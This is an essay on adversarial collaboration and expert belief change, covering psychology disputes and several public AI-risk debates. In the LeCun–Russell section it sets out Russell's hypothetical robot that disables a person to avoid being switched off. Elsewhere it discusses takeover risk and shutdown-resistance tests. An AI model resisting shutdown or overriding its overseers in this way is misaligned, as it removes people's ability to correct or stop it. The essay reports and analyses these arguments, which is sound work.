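Hertwig suggested the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that it would remove the mistake, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, acted as arbiter and collected the data. A different group of students estimated each category, so the mistake would show up as a higher average estimate for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

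| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one unrelated category added | Experiment 2: nothing added | Experiment 3: five categories added and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favored Kahneman, although participants did not make the mistake with any wording of a second story, about a man called James. Each side could then propose one more study. Hertwig removed the unrelated category, and the mistake disappeared with his wording, which Kahneman said completely surprised him. Kahneman added five other categories, and the mistake returned.

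Hertwig and Kahneman now agreed that people make the mistake more often when they are comparing categories, which neither had set out to test. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes overcome the influence of resemblance. But Kahneman thought experiments 1 and 3 had conclusively refuted the ambiguity explanation, while Hertwig thought it explained experiment 2 well. A later replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, reached a conclusion closer to Kahneman's.

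### The usual steps

Under Mellers and colleagues' protocol, the two sides first identify where they disagree and design a study that both accept as an informative test. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and says how it would interpret an unexpected result. An arbiter writes this down so that neither side can later dispute what it predicted. Both sides accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive and that each may propose another. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

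The three authors presented the method as new. Four months later, they apologized in an *Erratum* (2001) to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used a similar method in 1988 to settle a dispute about goal setting.

### Whether participants thought it was worth it

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them answered. Most had been adversaries, and three had been arbiters. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated", such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

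Nobody measured how large the changes were, and even the 34% may be too high. The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, and people who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent had not moved enough. No one thought the results favored the other side. This may be because people whose theories did badly were less willing to answer, but we would also expect it if everyone had Kahneman's extra 15 points.

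Fifteen of the 22 AI participants changed their estimates, so they look unusually flexible by this loose standard. But a psychologist whose confidence rose from 0.1% to 0.12% would probably have told an interviewer that it hadn't changed.

Small changes may also have been the right response to the evidence. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified a complete change because they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. Participants said they had learned when each side's theory held. One team found that a choice in its own analysis had caused part of the conflict. Most participants rated their collaborative work as better than their other research, and none rated it worse.

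Of the 29 respondents, 27 said they would take part in an adversarial collaboration again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances. These answers are probably too favorable, because every respondent came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. One project in the sample had collapsed into separate papers, and nobody from it replied.

### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

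Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, addressed an old dispute about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals. Some psychologists think conservatives are more rigid, some think the two groups are about equal, and others think people at both extremes are the most rigid. The team included researchers who had published in support of each view.

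The collaborators listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected every one that any member considered flawed. That left one measure, how far people revise a belief after seeing evidence. American participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. The statements came in matched pairs. One person might read that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another that state economies do better under Republican governors. A colleague who had not published in favor of any of the three views ran the analysis.

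Most of the 6,181 participants moved towards the evidence. Liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, and conservatives by 17.7 and 12.8. In the combined data, people whose self-rated conservatism was one standard deviation higher moved at most about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme moved 1 to 1.5 points less.

The team agreed on these numbers but recognized that people could reasonably interpret them differently. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point to the direction of the effect, and those who see no difference can point to its size. The researchers had deliberately not agreed on how large an effect would have to be to count, so the data could not settle the disagreement. In another recent collaboration, *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, one side said in advance that it would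 regard 20% support for restrictions as a problem. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but stating one makes it harder to back away from a position later.

Discarding every disputed measure also means that someone who dislikes the result can say that rigidity shows up in one of the other 43 measures. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration on theories of consciousness, describes a similar problem, which is that a test for which every theory can make a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them.

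### Minority faces and an AI assistant

Two sides moved closer to agreement on a narrower question. People tend to overestimate the share of whatever is scarce in a picture, such as blue marbles among red ones. A group of psychologists reported that people overestimate the share of the scarcer faces even more when those faces belong to a minority in their society. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, objected that this conclusion rested on a single experiment with white American participants.

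The two camps then worked together, using language models to extract each side's claims, identify the main disagreements and draft possible experiments (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, 2026). The researchers turned the drafts into two preregistered experiments. They varied both which ethnic group was scarce in the picture and which was the minority in the participants' own communities, to separate the two influences.

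People did overestimate more when the scarce faces belonged to a local minority, as the first group had claimed. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The AI may have contributed little to this convergence, since the study didn't include a comparison collaboration without AI. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI can make the process seem fairer to both sides. The question was also unusually easy to settle, because both camps had helped design an experiment that could show whether the extra effect existed.

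A separate dispute is about why people overestimate the size of minorities. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* argues that they do so because minority faces stand out. It rejects a rival model in which people adjust their estimates towards their prior beliefs about minorities' size. That model cannot explain why participants' estimates averaged more than 50% when 45% of the faces were Black.

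### Two theories of consciousness

In 2018, a group of neuroscientists began planning the most ambitious of these projects, a joint test of two theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory links consciousness to how a system combines information, and its supporters look for consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

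*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and Dehaene and Tononi are among its co-authors. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on what would count as passing or failing before the team recorded the brain activity of 256 people.

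Each theory did badly on one of its central predictions. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but the researchers didn't find one. Their equipment could probably have detected it, because the same sites responded strongly when the image appeared. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronized activity within the back of the brain, and the researchers didn't find that either.

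Neither side gave up its theory. The consortium declined to name a winner, and workspace supporters published their own interpretation of the data. The New York Times (2025) reported that the project had run into the bitter conflicts its organizers had hoped to avoid. The University of Birmingham, which took part, said in *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* that registering interpretations in advance had eliminated after-the-fact rationalization. That was optimistic, and Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. But a new interpretation is sometimes legitimate, because a prediction can fail due to an extra assumption when the theory behind it is sound.

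The theorists also had little reason to move towards each other's views. By one count there are more than 200 theories of consciousness (Bayne 2025, *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*), so a result against one of these two is hardly evidence for the other. But both camps were willing to continue. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include Tononi and the workspace researcher Lionel Naccache.

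### Disputes without an experiment

Judging by these cases, adversaries normally finish a joint project with most of their disagreement intact. But the psychologists and neuroscientists had experimental results to argue about. When the first Linda experiment surprised Hertwig, he could change one feature and run it again. No one can repeat the century with slower AI development and compare the outcomes, so the AI participants could only forecast how they would react to later evidence.

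The most common settlement in psychology is that each theory is right under different conditions. This is also of limited use for a single event such as an AI catastrophe, which will either happen by 2100 or not. A skeptic and a concerned expert might agree that catastrophe is likely if companies race to deploy AI they can't control, but they would still have to estimate how likely such a race is.

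The closest precedent may be Kahneman's work with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They relied on discussion instead of a new experiment, and took six or seven years to write one paper. They agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, but neither changed his overall attitude toward it. The participants in the AI collaboration had eight weeks and a harder subject, since researchers can often check whether a firefighter's or a nurse's intuition was correct.

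*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a template for disputes that don't involve experiments. In one of its statements, the critic acknowledges that their objections have not, in the time available, forced fundamental changes to the theory's main claims. A skeptic could sign a similar statement about the argument for AI catastrophe without accepting its conclusion, and a concerned expert could sign one about the skeptics' case.

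Experiments could test parts of the AI dispute, such as whether a training method stops current systems from resisting shutdown. Skeptics and concerned experts could design that test together. Before running it, they would need to record how much each result should change their estimates for 2100. Otherwise both sides could accept the data, as Bowes's team did, and keep their original views.

### What should count as success

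In 2001, Mellers and colleagues proposed judging a collaboration by whether it produced surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test. These criteria are sensible but rather easy to meet, since almost any group of capable researchers can report an insightful discussion.

A stricter standard is whether participants changed their beliefs about as much as they had said they would, given what happened. Organizers would have to record beliefs before and after, as Isch and colleagues recommend for future projects. Under this standard, a project can succeed even if the two sides end up further apart, as long as both had said that kind of evidence would push them apart. It can fail if they converge out of politeness or fatigue.

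The people who benefit most from an adversarial collaboration may be those watching it. Kahneman had devoted a chapter of a bestselling book to experiments on priming, in which subtle cues seemed to change people's behavior. He retracted the chapter after attempts to repeat such experiments failed, but he could not name an important opinion he had changed as a result. Many priming researchers never conceded. Yet graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the subject, and the field declined.

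Organizers of a future AI collaboration could measure this kind of benefit directly. They could randomly assign uninvolved researchers to read either the joint report or the best separate papers from each side, then ask them to forecast AI developments over the next two or three years. If those who read the joint report made more accurate forecasts, the collaboration would have been useful even if neither adversary had changed their mind.

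## Long public exchanges between named researchers

Most arguments about AI risk have no arbiter, no agreed test and no forecasts from before and after. Researchers hold them on blogs, social media and podcasts, and often the text is the only record. Unlike a survey, a transcript can show the exact claim at which two people stop making progress. But transcripts are poor evidence of how often experts change their minds, because only a few long exchanges survive in full, the participants chose to take part, and most were already known for the positions they defended.

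### Hanson, Ngo and Yudkowsky on what counts as evidence

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve its own software so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a process he called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that spread among competitors, as it had after the rise of farming and industry, so no project would get very far ahead.

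Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on what counts as good evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had already tested against data, and thought Yudkowsky's concepts had not been tested that way. Yudkowsky replied that economic history can't show what happens when intelligence itself improves, because human brains hardly changed during that time.

Neither man gave up his position. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011 and planned a new panel on the same question for October 2026, according to a sponsor's message in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

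Yudkowsky met a similar objection in 2021 from Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. They were discussing whether an AI capable enough to protect the world from other AIs would have to be dangerous itself. Yudkowsky thought so, because an AI that can find workable plans for very hard problems can also find ways around human interference. Ngo thought AIs might do valuable research without pursuing goals single-mindedly, and asked which predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought people learn why such a theory is convincing by working through many examples, which is hard to do for someone else in a conversation.

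The 2023 skeptics made much the same complaint as Hanson, that theory should count for little without real examples. Someone who distrusts a type of argument won't learn much from another one, however good it is. A survey that collected only risk estimates would record two different probabilities but not the reason for the difference.

### LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador on instrumental goals

In 2019, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined a discussion of the article on Facebook, and a reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

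Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. In a simple version, the reward is 1, a person will switch the robot off with probability p before it finishes, and the robot can disable that person without losing any reward. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them, so it does better by disabling them whenever p is above zero, even if it has no survival instinct or desire for power.

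LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In the simple version, a penalty k for harming the person cuts the robot's reward for doing so to 1 − k, so the robot leaves the person alone if k is larger than p.

Both men were right about the robot, but they disagreed about whether real designers could foresee every behavior that needs a penalty and whether they could correct their mistakes in time. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough. LeCun proposed several fallbacks, including physical attacks on the machine and a second AI built only to neutralize the first. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the second AI might be misaligned too.

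The conversation stalled most visibly over an example from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, which to him showed that people correct bad objectives. Russell said this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. They agreed on what had happened, so more facts about Facebook would not have settled the disagreement.

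Bengio tried to summarize both sides fairly. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If so, they disagreed partly about how much risk to tolerate. But this was Bengio's guess, and none of the others gave a probability.

LeCun later listed four points on which he thought he and Russell might agree: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable, people must change them when bad effects appear, and there should be an easy way to do this through training, much as parents teach children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could change. Bengio replied that as systems become more powerful, people have less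 warning and less time to correct them.

By the end, the dispute was much narrower than "Will AI want to dominate us?", but nobody announced a change of mind. Zador agreed that alignment was important and unsolved, though he may have thought so all along. Four years later, Bengio and LeCun argued on opposite sides of the Munk Debate.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky both feared advanced AI, but in 2021 they disagreed about how abruptly it would arrive. Christiano expected AI to speed up the economy noticeably for some years before it became overwhelming, and Yudkowsky thought the world might get little such warning. They tried to find an earlier event whose odds they clearly disagreed on.

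Yudkowsky named several developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and thought the world would face the main danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end of the world looked close, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

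Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six hard problems. Christiano set out the forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

| Outcome at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
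|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest could win gold | 8% | at least 16% |
| Such an AI could solve the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast |

Christiano had earlier given AI less than a 4% chance of gold. He explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he raised the figure after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for medals. The only clear change in either forecast therefore came from looking at the evidence, and Yudkowsky's arguments may have had little to do with it.

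In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had won, although his figure also implied that gold was unlikely. Experts in the 2022 tournament had been about as doubtful as Christiano.

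### What the Olympiad result showed

Christiano had said that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice Christiano's probability (16% against 8%). An observer who trusted the two men equally would now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

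One reader thought a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable than two, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice on weighting into a footnote. Even at a factor of two per bet, someone who started ten times as confident in Christiano's general outlook as in Yudkowsky's would need to see Christiano lose more than three independent bets before trusting them equally.

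Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, from 30% to about 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds. With a starting probability of 30%, Christiano already took Yudkowsky's scenario quite seriously.

The actual result justified a somewhat smaller change in belief. Christiano had said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Gemini lost seven points, all on problem 6, which counted as the hardest in 2025 under his rule.

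Christiano had also explained in advance why the bet would be weak evidence about the main dispute. It tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Christiano expected progress to be smooth in areas where many companies compete and invest heavily, but few had invested in theorem proving. He thought many other questions would be more informative, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed on.

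When the market finally resolved, one commenter had lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

Christiano's expectations have since changed far more than one bet could justify. In November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies did not slow down, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture, apart from the timing, is very close to the one he might have given in 2016. He seems to have changed his mind about when the danger would come but kept his general account of it.

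### A joint statement from two opposing camps

In April 2025, two widely read publications made very different forecasts. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI automating its own research and quickly becoming superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expected AI to spread over decades, as electricity did.

The "AI 2027" camp and Narayanan and Kapoor first criticized each other in public. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the camp disputed six of the pair's claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it without solving alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explained why a middle ground was hard to find.

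In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists 11 points of agreement, several of which come close to the disputed questions without settling them. In the statement, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, and faster and cheaper.

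| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will be a normal technology and spread gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within ten years | The world would not be normal | Whether it will happen |
| Benchmarks | AI could match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much this says about real jobs |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defense | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
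| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an intelligence explosion |

They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need the expertise to follow the industry. They supported independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers.

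The statement looks much more like a discovery of agreement than a change of mind. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Nobody recorded those views beforehand, but the main open questions are the ones the two camps had been arguing about in public.

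Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen moved their forecasts for strong AGI a little later after "AI 2027" was published. By November, Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. This brought them closer to Kapoor and Narayanan, but the three forecasters attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

Some of the agreement also required little concession. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that strong AGI within ten years would transform the world because they don't expect it to arrive by then. They said that if it did, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

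Agreement about the next few years makes the larger dispute harder to settle. As the 2023 cruxes showed, two people can't expect an event to bring them closer together if they give it the same probability. Both camps expected AI to do well on benchmarks, so high scores would do little to change either camp's view. A more useful test might be whether AI companies automate their own research, since Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their thesis would more likely be wrong if that happened.

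A forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is evidence against that forecast, at least if mathematics is a science.

### The November 2026 debate

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel writes that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

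Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Their odds differed by at least a factor of four, while those of the median skeptic and the median concerned participant in 2023 differed by a factor of more than 300. But these gaps are on different questions, and people who agree on when powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about what it will do. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about whether the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice is much evidence of that.

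They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the US should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty might be necessary. Patel doesn't say that either of them changed his mind during the conversation, so they again seem to have already agreed on these points.

Both had probably changed their forecasts before the debate. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu opens with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. During 2025, Kokotajlo had changed his forecast for strong AGI to a later date, but by the time of the debate he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. These comparisons are inexact because the definitions differ. Still, Kokotajlo's forecasts moved in both directions between April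 2025 and November 2026, apparently in response to the pace of AI progress.

In the transcript, Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's description of his view, which a short summary could easily have repeated. Patel had introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said he instead expected people to lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, which leaves open whether anyone would survive.

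### Conceding in front of an audience

Public debaters have reasons to avoid conceding that are unrelated to the evidence. Their supporters are watching, and an opponent can quote a concession for years. In his first long reply to Russell in 2019, LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. Conceding after that would have meant accepting the insult too. Russell answered one of the replies by asking sarcastically whether 2 + 2 was still 4. The exchange became more constructive after Bengio's summary, which described the disagreement in a way that made neither man look foolish.

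The two 2025 camps also did better without an audience. In June, Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated "Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?" on a podcast, published as Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). The workshop that led to the joint statement was a month later. It also lasted two days instead of 72 minutes, different members of each camp attended, and their task was to locate disagreements rather than win an argument. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

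An audience probably isn't the main reason experts don't change their minds. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration argued on a private forum, and the published report used pseudonyms, yet their estimates barely changed. They still had colleagues watching, and perhaps pride to protect, but they had much less to lose than LeCun or Russell.

Publicity can make a concession easier if the debaters have agreed on its terms in advance. Christiano had said publicly what a gold medal would mean, so when he confirmed the result, he lost one bit of credit and changed his forecasts modestly. He would have lost far more by denying it. LeCun and Russell never said what would count against their views, so either could treat almost anything that happened later as support.

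## Experts who changed their estimates over time

Yoshua Bengio knew the case for AI catastrophe in 2019, when he summarized both sides of the debate between LeCun and Russell, but he only began warning the public about it in 2023. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

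Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind mainly because he came to suspect that digital systems might learn better than biological ones. Thousands of copies of one AI model can each learn something different and share it with all the others, which people can't do.

Both men were talking mainly about when powerful AI would arrive. Neither seems to have published a probability of catastrophe before 2023, so we can't tell how far their risk estimates moved. Hinton now gives 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

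Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's change is better documented. In July 2025 he suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to an episode summary from the Limitless Podcast. Sixteen months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He recalled that earlier in 2026 he would have said at least most of a decade, which is roughly consistent with the 2025 figure.

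Patel attributes his change of mind to three months of debates, on and off his podcast, and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. The essay focuses on the progress, including an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It also cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But the conversations may have mattered more than the essay's focus suggests. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", worked with Patel on significant parts of the essay. If Patel had spent those months working with a well-prepared skeptic, he might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence.

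In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) keeps his main reason for doubt, which is that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He had argued this for a year and a half, and says that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't be his video editor. He changed his mind about whether this weakness would hold back AI research, where researchers can check progress automatically, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A reader who uses AI at work every day was unconvinced, and told him "this is not what I am seeing at all".

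In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith says that the risk itself has changed and that he is "a lot more worried" about AI killing people than he was three years earlier. He had previously imagined AIs taking over civilization but treating humanity kindly.

### People who became less worried

In September 2025, Nathan Young, who writes about forecasting, wrote in *my ai vibes are shifting* that his probability of doom had fallen from perhaps 5% to about 1%. He still thought AI was probably a very serious issue and that people should try to understand it, but not necessarily slow it down in the next two years.

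Young wrote the post in about half an hour and warned that he might be very wrong. One consideration on his list, which he marked as uncertain, was whether AI could keep growing on trend given the high cost of chips and energy, but he hadn't done the calculation. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why the items on the list together should lower the estimate from 5% to 1%.

Public accounts of becoming less worried, like Young's, seem to be rarer than accounts of growing alarm. This may be because fewer people have become calmer, but other explanations are at least as likely. Journalists are more likely to cover a scientist who quits a famous company to warn the world than one whose worry fades gradually, with no event to report. People who work in AI safety may also be reluctant to tell colleagues that the problem now looks smaller to them. The concerned participants who were reassured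 by policy news in 2023 told researchers so only because a study regularly asked for their forecasts. Counting published changes of mind is therefore a poor way to tell which direction expert opinion is moving.

### Sooner or later, and more or less dangerous

Many of these accounts describe experts changing their estimate of when dangerously capable AI will arrive, which can shift a lot without much effect on their estimate of the risk. A person's risk estimate for this century is roughly the chance that such AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Someone who puts the first at 90% and the second at 10% has an overall estimate of 9%. If they become certain that such AI will arrive by 2030, the total rises only to 10%. The 2023 skeptics were in this position because they already expected very capable AI by 2100.

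There are two exceptions. If a forecast has a deadline such as 2035, the expected date of AGI matters a great deal, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 will give almost no chance of an AI catastrophe by the deadline. Expecting AGI sooner can also raise the probability they give to catastrophe at any time, if they think people will have too little time to prepare.

An expert can change their forecast of when powerful AI will arrive without changing their view of the danger, as Paul Christiano seems to have done. Journalists sometimes treat the two changes as one. When Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for powerful AI later, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described him as rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

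### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked authors at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The survey had 738 respondents in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. In the surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

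| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome (mean) | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

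Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The median estimate of extinction risk stayed the same, and the mean fell by over a third. So a year of surprising progress changed what researchers expected AI to do without making them, as a group, more worried about extinction.

The wording of the risk question partly explains this. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and estimate its effects "in the long run", with no date specified. A researcher could therefore have answered 5% in both years while coming to think that a catastrophe before 2100 was somewhat more likely.

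The surveys also don't show that researchers became less worried on average, because each drew a new sample instead of tracking the same people. The mean can fall if a few people with very high estimates answer the first survey and ignore the second. The 2023 survey covered four more publication venues than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the added venues probably don't explain the fall. In 2019, another team surveyed 524 authors from two of the same conferences, and their median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Researchers may have become less worried after 2016 and then more worried again, but a different set of respondents is a simpler explanation.

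Question wording also changed the expected date more than that year of progress did. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it within 17. Both surveys used a mixture of the two versions, so wording can't explain the 13-year shift, but the 17-year gap suggests that many researchers had no firm date in mind.

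AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results "should be out soon", but they don't seem to have appeared. The newest published answers to the extinction question are therefore three years old.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. This may be a large shift, but the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Researchers could also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks without changing their estimate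 of extinction risk.

### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same forecasters for three years. It recruited over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those from the summer of 2025.

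| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

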